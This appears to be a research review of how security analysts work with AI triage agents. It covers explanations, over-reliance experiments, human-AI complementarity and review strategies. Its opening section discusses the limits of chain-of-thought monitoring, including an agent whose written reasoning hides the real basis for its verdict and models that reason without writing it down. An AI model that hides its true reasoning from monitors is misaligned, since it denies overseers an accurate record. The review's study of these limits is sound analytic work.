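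A language model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) is also an incomplete record. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning), coverage (whether it includes everything needed to reach the answer) and faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached the answer). The paper's method measures only legibility and coverage. An agent could write a clear and complete case against a tunnel based on the tunnel's address and traffic, even if the ticket's mention of BlueAlpha had determined its verdict from the start.

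The written reasoning is still worth reading, though it may become less informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Training with rewards, and training on text generated by other models, can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. The researchers acknowledge that these two abilities are imperfect measures of how much a reader would miss, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

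Training can also distort the reasoning indirectly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that rewarding a model for answers that look good may affect the reasoning that comes before them, because some of the same parameters often produce both. If a company trained a triage agent to write reports that analysts accept, the agent might also learn to produce reasoning that looks more acceptable.

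Humans and AI both give incomplete explanations, although Mohsin and colleagues list explainability among the differences between human and AI thinking. SOCs already rely on analysts who can't fully explain their verdicts, and a colleague reading a ticket often needs less than a full explanation.

An explanation describes why someone reached a verdict, while evidence lets the reader reach one independently. "The transfer looked suspicious" is an explanation. A log record showing that the laptop sent four gigabytes to an unknown address at 2 a.m. is evidence, and an analyst can check it whatever the agent's real reasons were. Banstola and colleagues saw this effect when they added screenshots, which let analysts verify the lookups themselves.

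Evidence can still mislead if the agent has left something out. The agent might cite ten genuine records of harmless activity but never have run the search that would have found an attack. A list of every search, including those that failed or found nothing, would help the analyst spot some gaps, but she would still have to work out what the agent should have searched for.

### Explainable AI in working SOCs

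Researchers were trying to make security software explainable before language models became common. Many of their methods show how much each input contributed to a result. Suppose a classifier gives alerts an average score of 0.10 and gives one particular alert 0.82. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the difference among the inputs. It might attribute 0.40 to the amount of data sent, 0.25 to the time of day, 0.10 to the destination and −0.03 to the type of device.

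These figures show what raised the score, but not whether the activity was harmless. An analyst who reads that the hour added 0.25 to the score still has to find out whether a backup runs at that time.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. For instance, the classifier might have labelled the transfer harmless if the data had gone to the usual backup server. Ndichu and colleagues consider this type particularly suitable for SOCs because it suggests what to investigate next. Here, the analyst would check the destination.

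In 2022 Nyre-Yu and colleagues reported on early experience with an explainable AI tool given to analysts for their real work. According to Hahn and colleagues, the analysts used it little, and it did not make them more accurate. Hahn and colleagues also cite Rastogi and colleagues, who found that generic explanations often did not help analysts under time pressure, and that these analysts needed something short that they could act on. In a study by Mink and colleagues, also cited by Hahn and colleagues, analysts preferred tools that complemented their existing detection rules and gave them context to help verify a result.

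This suggests that the analysts mostly wanted help with the alert, not an explanation of how the software works. Ndichu and colleagues list similarly practical obstacles. The explanations often appear outside the tools analysts use, don't correspond to security concepts, and slow down live investigations.

Language models can at least improve the wording of alert explanations. Ndichu and colleagues describe PAIEL, a system that gives a model extra information about network protocols and the circumstances of an event. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and useful than those of a model without this information. But a readable explanation of an event may still misstate why software flagged it.

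*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) is more encouraging than the early field study. It reports that the style of a security assistant's explanations measurably affected users' trust, accuracy and workload. It recommends giving experienced analysts detailed explanations they can manipulate, such as counterfactuals. However, it measured individual decisions rather than months of use in a working SOC, where Nyre-Yu and colleagues' tool had failed to catch on.

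### Alignment Games and the meaning of "malicious"

Some misunderstandings remain even when an analyst and an AI have the same evidence, because they understand a word differently. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a client who asks for a poster to be more appealing to a five-year-old. The client wants less text and bolder shapes, but the AI adds bright colours and cartoons, which is also a reasonable reading of the request. If the client then complains that the poster is "too childish", the AI may change the colours and leave all the text.

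Subramonyam and colleagues propose that people and AI systems repair the concept itself, rather than correct one output after another. An alignment game is a structured conversation for doing this:

1. An odd result or a complaint suggests that the partners mean different things.
2. One of them makes a "move" to locate the difference or reduce it.
3. The other accepts the move, rejects it, offers an alternative or carries out part of it.
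4. They revise their interpretations in light of the response.
5. They check whether any remaining difference matters for the task. If it does, they make another move.

An analyst or an AI agent can give the other a fact about the situation, change how the other thinks about it, or directly revise the concept the other is applying. In triage, an analyst might tell the agent that a laptop belongs to payroll, ask it to imagine a student showing a project to a friend, or tell it to give less weight to a source's reputation.

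The method would suit the four university tickets where the firewall had already dropped the traffic, because the Companion and the analysts may have meant different things by "malicious". In an alignment game, the Companion would show what it counted towards "malicious", such as a match with a known attack signature. The analyst could add that whether the traffic got through also matters. They might then agree on a separate label for blocked attempts and try it on a few old tickets. If the disagreement disappeared, it would have been about the label rather than how to weigh the evidence.

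Subramonyam and colleagues say the agent's display is meant to give the analyst and the agent something they can both inspect and revise. It would not necessarily show how the model works internally. The analyst would check later verdicts to see whether her revision had worked.

This theory has not yet been tested. Subramonyam and colleagues developed it from research on cognition, a review of existing systems, and more than 200 hours of discussion between two of them. They give three examples, about writing quiz questions, combining computer-generated sketches, and finding evidence for an essay. In each, they take a problem from an earlier study of an AI tool and suggest how a game might have solved it. They say that these examples are not evaluations, and none involves security.

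A game on every alert would be much too slow, because the university's analysts often finished a ticket in about ten minutes and seldom sent the Companion a further message. But the result of one conversation could apply to every alert from the same rule. Ten minutes on the tunnel rule would come to 40 seconds for each of the 15 tunnel tickets that the Companion had marked uncertain, and the analyst could have that conversation when the queue was short.

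The method may even help an analyst who knows only that "something feels off". In that situation, Subramonyam and colleagues suggest looking for more evidence before trying to fix anything. An agent could show her the strange login next to several ordinary ones and ask which details differ, much as police show a witness pictures of facial features. This would take time, so it makes sense only for alerts that already deserve a long investigation.

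### Coordination through roles and procedures

Explicit procedures may seem to make this mutual knowledge unnecessary. Drivers coordinate with strangers at high speed by following rules and using indicators, without knowing what the other drivers are thinking. Klein and colleagues themselves observe that bureaucracies with high staff turnover use explicit procedures to make up for the lack of shared experience. A SOC has many such procedures, including tiers, checklists, escalation criteria and a standard report. A night-shift analyst can take over a ticket from someone she has never met.

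The same approach works with an agent. Banstola and colleagues think analysts accepted the Companion partly because its actions and reports mirrored those of a manual investigation. An analyst knew where in its report to find the device's owner without knowing anything about language models. She also knew it would not block anything while she was busy, because its tools were read-only.

For routine alerts, an analyst needs to know what the AI agent will check, what it will deliver and what it is allowed to do. Procedures can settle all of this in advance. They are one way to meet Klein and colleagues' requirement for predictability, which concerns what partners do rather than how they think. It is therefore too strong to say that each side must be able to predict and question the other, if that means understanding how the other reasons.

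But people following a procedure don't learn the reasons for a decision unless someone passes them on. Klein and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas to Miami on which an airline dispatcher noticed thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and air traffic control. The next control centre put the plane back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming the controllers knew about the storms. The dispatcher thought the matter was settled and had turned to some of the 30 other flights he was handling. The plane was trapped behind the storms, ran low on fuel and finally flew through them.

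Everyone was doing a defined job, but the second control centre had not received the reason for the new route. A triage report can fail in the same way if it gives a verdict but omits the fact that would make the next reader reconsider it. Adding the reason takes little effort, but the writer has to realise that it matters.

Procedures also encourage people to draw conclusions from what a report leaves out. If analysts always record related alerts, a report that mentions none implies that there were none. This shortcut is useful between trained colleagues but dangerous if an agent searched the wrong hour, found nothing and left the section empty.

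Novel alerts cause the most trouble because nobody has written a procedure for them. When 3CX ran a normal check by uploading its infected app to VirusTotal, the result looked normal, and nothing in it showed that the check was unsuitable for this attack. Likewise, an agent can fill in every field of a standard report on an unfamiliar attack as neatly as it would for a student's tunnel, so the analyst has no obvious reason to question it.

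A SOC could also add a procedure for this, such as requiring the agent to pass on unfamiliar alerts with the evidence but no verdict. That would give the analyst a clear signal to investigate for herself. However, the agent would first have to recognise that an alert was unfamiliar. Klein and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for this kind of signal tend to make automation send it too early or too late. A sensitive threshold might interrupt analysts all day over harmless new software, while a less sensitive one could miss an attacker whose tunnel looked like a class project.

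## Reliance: what analysts do with an AI verdict

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe what people do, which may not match how much they trust the AI. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. An analyst who distrusts an AI agent may still accept its verdict at the end of a long shift.

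An analyst who accepts a wrong AI verdict might have made the same mistake alone. A stricter definition of over-reliance therefore counts only the wrong verdicts that she accepts but would have rejected after inspecting the alert herself. Experimenters can't tell from a single alert what she would have decided without the AI, so they compare analysts who see its verdict with analysts who don't.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that over-reliance can cause. An analyst commits an error of commission if she isolates a healthy laptop because the agent wrongly classified it as infected, and an error of omission if she overlooks an attack because the agent didn't flag it. Neither kind of error began with language models. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts who face a constant stream of mostly useless alerts also rely too much on the severity scores that older tools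 assign to those alerts.

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. If an analyst judges 70 per cent of alerts correctly, an agent 85 per cent and the two together 80 per cent, the agent has helped the analyst, but they have not achieved complementarity because the agent alone would have been right more often.

### Microsoft's trial with planted errors

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how 167 professional security analysts used an agent's verdicts on suspicious emails. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, under one of three randomly assigned conditions:

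- 52 analysts worked without AI, on emails in random order.
- 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the front of the queue.
- 59 had the same queue order but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an agent had set the order.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so analysts had no mistakes to catch. Bono therefore reversed the verdict on some emails and added a plausible explanation for each wrong verdict. Each queue had 20 harmless emails and five malicious ones, and the agent's verdict was wrong on one of each. This roughly matched the accuracy Microsoft had measured on large samples. Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 80 per cent of the "malicious" ones and 95 per cent of the "not malicious" ones were correct.

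The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent, whether or not they had seen it.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Same verdict, analysts with AI | Same verdict, analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

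Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed 46 per cent of those attacks, while analysts without AI missed 17 per cent of them. The difference of 29 percentage points is a fair estimate of over-reliance in the strict sense. A "malicious" verdict had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant whether the verdict was right or wrong.

Consistent with this, the university's analysts accepted every benign draft the Companion wrote and often overruled its more serious verdicts. One likely reason is that a "malicious" verdict gives an analyst something to check. In one of Bono's examples, the agent's explanation described a fake DocuSign notice with a suspicious link. Its explanation for a harmless email mostly listed things it had not found, which is much harder to verify.

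Some of the deference was also reasonable. Analysts in the trial earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so their best choice was to call an email malicious whenever they thought the chance that it was malicious was above 20 per cent. An analyst who believes that only 5 per cent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts are wrong should overrule one only if the evidence she sees is more than 4.75 times as common in malicious emails as in harmless ones. She will miss more of the planted attacks but raise fewer false alarms, and analysts with AI did raise far fewer.

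The 46 per cent may partly reflect the order of the emails. For analysts with AI, the planted attack was among 20 emails towards the back of the queue, and some may have missed it because they had stopped expecting attacks by then. Comparing them with the group that had the same order without verdicts could settle this, but Bono doesn't report how often that group missed the attack.

The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to catch, because they were emails that the real agent had correctly labelled malicious. Emails that the agent mislabels may well mislead people too, so analysts without AI might miss more than 17 per cent of them.

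The reassuring result about "malicious" verdicts is less certain than it looks. Each analyst saw only one harmless email with that planted error, so the trial could not rule out a rise of about 20 points in how often analysts wrongly accepted the verdict.

A benchmark of a different vendor's agent can't fill these gaps. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts who used Dropzone AI's product in simulated investigations finished 45 to 61 per cent faster and were 22 to 29 per cent more accurate. But according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the study covered escalated alerts, where a person has to confirm a malicious finding. It therefore didn't test the most damaging mistake in Bono's trial, which was trusting an agent that had found nothing.

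### The gains, and what they depend on

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case with the original 93 emails, and that once the agent clears an email, the SOC closes it without anyone reading it. With the planted errors and a queue in which 20 per cent of emails were malicious, the figure was 3.1.

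In both cases, about 83 per cent of the gain came from putting the flagged emails first and not reading the rest, and about 17 per cent came from the verdicts and explanations. Bono asked the analysts in the trial to judge all 25 emails, then calculated what would have happened if they had read only the flagged ones.

Bono's percentages can also be used to compare other ways of dividing the work. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose a SOC receives 500 reported emails, 100 of them malicious. Its agent flags 80 of the malicious emails and misses 20, and it also flags 20 harmless ones. If analysts see the verdicts and read everything, they catch

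80 × 0.88 + 20 × 0.54 ≈ 81

of the malicious emails, because they confirm 88 per cent of the correct flags and catch 54 per cent of the attacks that the agent missed.

| Who decides | Emails analysts read | Malicious emails caught, of 100 | Harmless emails called malicious, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without AI | 500 | 82 | 143 |
| Analysts with AI, reading everything | 500 | 81 | 64 |
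| Analysts with AI, reading only flagged emails | 100 | 70 | 11 |
| The agent alone | 0 | 80 | 20 |

When analysts read every email, the agent hardly changes how many attacks they catch, but it cuts their false alarms by more than half. When they read only the flagged ones, they have 80 per cent fewer emails to read but catch about 11 fewer attacks.

In the last row of the table, an analyst who checks the flagged emails removes about nine false alarms but also throws out about ten real attacks. Under the trial's scoring, which counts a missed attack as four times as bad as a false alarm, the agent would do better without her. Under-reliance leads to about as many missed attacks here as accepting the agent's wrong verdicts does.

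### Whether to close cleared emails unread

Bono recommends closing the emails that the agent clears, arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent on those emails and spend a lot of time reading them. He also concludes that AI improves productivity without reducing protection. With the planted errors, analysts who read only the flagged emails would have caught 70 per cent of attacks, while analysts without AI caught 79 per cent. After he adjusted for differences in experience, the gap was four points and not statistically significant.

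A gap that is not statistically significant may still be real. Some loss is certain here, because analysts who read the cleared emails caught 54 per cent of the attacks among them and will catch none if they stop reading those emails.

In the 500-email example, the analysts would have to read about 37 cleared emails for each extra attack they caught, and they would also raise about five false alarms. At two minutes an email, that is a little over an hour per attack, not counting the time spent on the false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm the phishing email could do. An hour is easy to justify if the email would have given an attacker the finance director's password, but harder to justify if other defences would have blocked the link. Attacks were rarer in Bono's original sample, at about 12 per cent of emails. At that rate, analysts would have to read about 69 cleared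 emails for each extra attack.

The case for closing them unread becomes much stronger as the agent improves. The next table, also calculated from Bono's percentages, assumes that analysts respond to each verdict as they did in the trial.

| Malicious emails the agent catches, of 100 | Caught if analysts read everything | Caught if analysts read only flagged emails | Lost by closing the rest unread |
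|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 74 | 53 | 22 |
| 80 | 81 | 70 | 11 |
| 97 | 87 | 85 | 2 |

The top row roughly matches the best of the five common designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested on network alerts, and the bottom row matches their own design, AIDA. At about 93 per cent, analysts who read only flagged emails would catch as many attacks as analysts working without AI. Above that, it is hard to argue against closing unflagged emails unread, provided the SOC has measured the agent's accuracy on the SOC's own emails.

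But analysts' behaviour probably wouldn't stay the same. If they rarely found an attack among the cleared emails, they would have less reason to look carefully, and might catch fewer than 54 per cent of the attacks the agent missed. When the agent is very accurate, analysts' mistakes also let through more attacks than the agent's do. In the bottom row, the agent misses only three attacks, but analysts reject almost 12 of the 97 it correctly flagged.

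### Why full review lowered detection in a simulation

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, found the same problem in a simulation. Its three detectors together flag 98.4 per cent of attacks and 14.3 per cent of harmless events. A human reviewer confirms 90 per cent of the real attacks and 5 per cent of the false alarms they review. If nobody reviews an alert, software acts on it.

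If r is the share of alerts that people review, then

share of attacks acted on = 0.984 × (0.90 × r + 1 − r)

share of harmless events acted on = 0.143 × (0.05 × r + 1 − r)

As r rose from 12 to 100 per cent, the share of harmless events acted on fell from 0.126 to 0.007, but detection also fell, from 0.971 to 0.885. Reviewers lower detection each time they reject a real attack, and they can't raise it by adding attacks the software missed, because they see only what it has flagged.

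This result comes from the design of the model, so the simulation isn't independent evidence that human review is harmful. Reviewers who also looked at unflagged events might find some of the missed attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that more review would look better if the automatic response sometimes failed, and that reviewing alerts by priority instead of at random would help.

They conclude that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Their equations don't support this if each kind of error does a fixed amount of harm, because both error rates change in a straight line as r increases, so one extreme or the other would be best. With their assumption that 2 per cent of events are attacks, moving from 12 per cent to full review prevents about 68 wrongful actions for each extra attack missed. Full review would therefore be better than minimal review only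 if a missed attack did less harm than about 68 wrongful actions.

The simulation's assumption that reviewers accept only 5 per cent of wrong "malicious" verdicts is also generous, since Bono's analysts accepted 54 per cent. At that rate, full review would reduce wrongful actions only from 0.143 to about 0.077. The planted emails may have been unusually misleading, but the rate for people who review alerts all day could well be closer to 54 per cent than to 5.

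### When people and AI do better together

In many other tasks, too, people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, expressing differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

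The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, adding AI gave an average gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people gave a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One of the experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, used the same kind of advice for several tasks. In recognising birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent.

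Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, analysts would add the most value on alerts they understand better than the agent does, such as those about the university's tunnels, and the least on alerts where they most need help.

The AI in those experiments was mostly older and not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to repeat the review on 420 papers about generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Better models have therefore not removed the problem, at least in the published experiments. The agents may have made errors in selecting and reading the papers, and only a minority of the comparisons included the AI working alone. But the two reviews share almost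 no studies and reach the same conclusion.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put 1,886 questions on general knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception to GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people. On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time and a majority vote of the people 49.9 per cent. The people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so a system that always chose correctly between their answers could have improved on the AI alone by at most 8.9 percentage points.

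In practice, combining people's answers with the AI's added only 0.4 points. The best methods used the people's answer only when the AI had low confidence and theirs was high enough by comparison. This didn't work well because the AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at showing whether it was right. The study was far too small to distinguish a 0.4-point gain from random variation.

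Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, had an effect similar to that in Bono's trial. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when its first answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was correct.

The participants were members of the public, and GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025. Analysts would presumably be right more often on security alerts, so the 8.9 per cent may not apply in a SOC. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder for people to spot.

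Interface design may also help less than its advocates hope. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer interfaces changed how often participants followed the AI's advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and more than two-thirds of those overrides replaced correct advice. That share partly reflects how often the advice was right, since correct advice creates more opportunities for a mistaken override.

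Differences between analysts and AI are useful when each catches errors the other misses, but only if analysts still use their own judgement after seeing the agent's verdict. In Bono's study, analysts without AI recognised most of the planted attacks, and those with AI missed more of them. The first group's results show that analysts had everything they needed to recognise most of the attacks, so neither missing information nor a different way of thinking explains the extra misses.

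### The time spent checking

One response is to check AI output more carefully, and many security workers say they already do. In May 2026 the professional body ISC2 surveyed 856 cybersecurity professionals who use AI at work. Of these, 65 per cent said they spent more time than a year earlier deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63 per cent said they spent more time reviewing AI output (ISC2, *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles*, 2026).

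AI may still save more time than it takes. People who use AI for more of their work have more of its output to check, and 48 per cent said AI had reduced their stress, compared with 32 per cent who said it had increased it. Those with more stress were more likely to report spending extra time deciding when to trust the AI (76 per cent, against 57 per cent of those with less stress), but the survey can't show which caused which.

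The survey also doesn't show how well people check AI output. Half of respondents said that their organisation holds the human decision-maker accountable when an AI recommendation is wrong, yet 24 per cent were often or very often expected to act on AI output without fully understanding how it was produced. An analyst in that position may spend a long time on checks that protect her from blame but find few errors. The survey covered the whole profession, so its results may not hold for SOC analysts.

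### Judging before seeing the verdict

A SOC can try to reduce over-reliance by hiding the agent's verdict until the analyst has recorded her own. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an easy answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to aviation and medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. It cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied on wrong advice significantly less after they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken.

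This remedy has the most direct experimental support of those compared here, but the experiments did not involve security analysts. People made better decisions with the stricter versions but found them less pleasant to use. Singh and colleagues also warn that delaying the AI's recommendation may cause under-reliance, particularly among experienced analysts who already distrust the AI.

Bono's trial gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. If analysts judged all 500 emails without seeing the agent's verdicts, and the SOC investigated every email that either the analysts or the agent called malicious, the SOC would catch about 97 of the 100 attacks. That total is the 80 the agent caught plus 83 per cent of the 20 it missed. No other arrangement considered so far does as well, though the real number would be lower if the agent's genuine misses also fooled people.

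The SOC would also investigate about 153 harmless emails and save no reading time. This makes sense for a small number of alerts on important machines, but not for a queue the SOC bought the agent to shorten.

### Showing evidence first

An agent could instead present its evidence and leave the verdict to the analyst. ContextBuddy, an assistant built by Singh and colleagues, shows which measurements count for and against each type of attack but doesn't recommend an answer. Its users, mostly novices, were more accurate with it, but none of them saw a version with a recommendation, so the experiment can't show that leaving out the verdict caused the improvement.

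*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* included 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each handled 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation. Accuracy was 65 per cent with a confidence display alone, 71 per cent with a short written rationale, 78 per cent with a counterfactual explanation and 82 per cent with a confidence display that participants could expand to see the rationale. Novices tended to accept fluent written rationales uncritically.

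This suggests that an agent's prose is a poor guide for people who can't check it. But every style came with a recommendation, and the results combine cases where the recommendation was right with cases where it was wrong, so participants may have been more accurate because they caught the AI's errors or because they accepted more of its correct advice. The sample was small, and the paper describes its design advice as preliminary.

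Evidence is most likely to help if checking it is much easier than redoing the investigation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance under this condition, and other research in which explanations increased over-reliance. The screenshots that Banstola and colleagues added to the Companion meet this condition for a single lookup. The condition is harder to meet for a "not malicious" verdict, because no screenshot can show everything the agent failed to look for.

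### Sampling closed alerts

A SOC that closes cleared alerts unread can still have analysts read a random sample of them. In the 500-email example, the agent clears 400 emails, 20 of them malicious. A sample of 100 would contain about five attacks, and analysts who didn't know the agent's verdict would catch about four. That is a small gain in protection, but the SOC can use the results to roughly estimate how often the agent misses attacks, which it needs for the calculations above.

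If possible, the analysts shouldn't know which emails come from the sample. At the trial's rates, analysts who saw the agent's "not malicious" verdicts would find fewer than three of the five attacks, so the agent would look better than it is.

Sophos already does this with its triage software, so the remedy is practical in a working SOC. But nobody there tested whether the results changed how much analysts relied on the software.

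*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. Explanations were associated with better results than either people or AI achieved alone when participants learned whether their answers were right, and with worse results when they didn't. The comparison is between different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the result. But an analyst can hardly learn when to trust an agent if she never finds out when it was wrong.

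Sampling works less well where attacks are very rare. If one closed alert in 1,000 were an attack, a sample of 500 would have only about a 40 per cent chance of containing even one. In that case, a SOC would learn more from staged attacks.

### Routing by alert type

A SOC could assign each type of alert to either analysts or the agent, depending on which handles it better, instead of having analysts check everything the agent does. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. They call this analysis exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may also differ from the others in other ways. Their earlier review found only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few for a clear result.

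Bono's proposal is also a form of routing, but it uses the agent's verdict on each email to decide what a person sees. Professional analysts supplied its data, so it has more support from security work than any rule based on alert type. Its weakness is that nobody reads the attacks the agent misses. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that routing by the agent's confidence instead may not help much, since an agent can be confident and wrong.

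A rule based on alert type avoids this problem because the type is known before the agent investigates. The university might send tunnel alerts from finance computers to an analyst and let the agent close routine alerts about successful mail logins. None of the studies discussed here tested such a rule on security analysts.

The rule would also depend on how well the SOC knows whether the analysts or the agent handles each type of alert better. To find out, the SOC would have to check a sample of the alerts closed by both the analysts and the agent.
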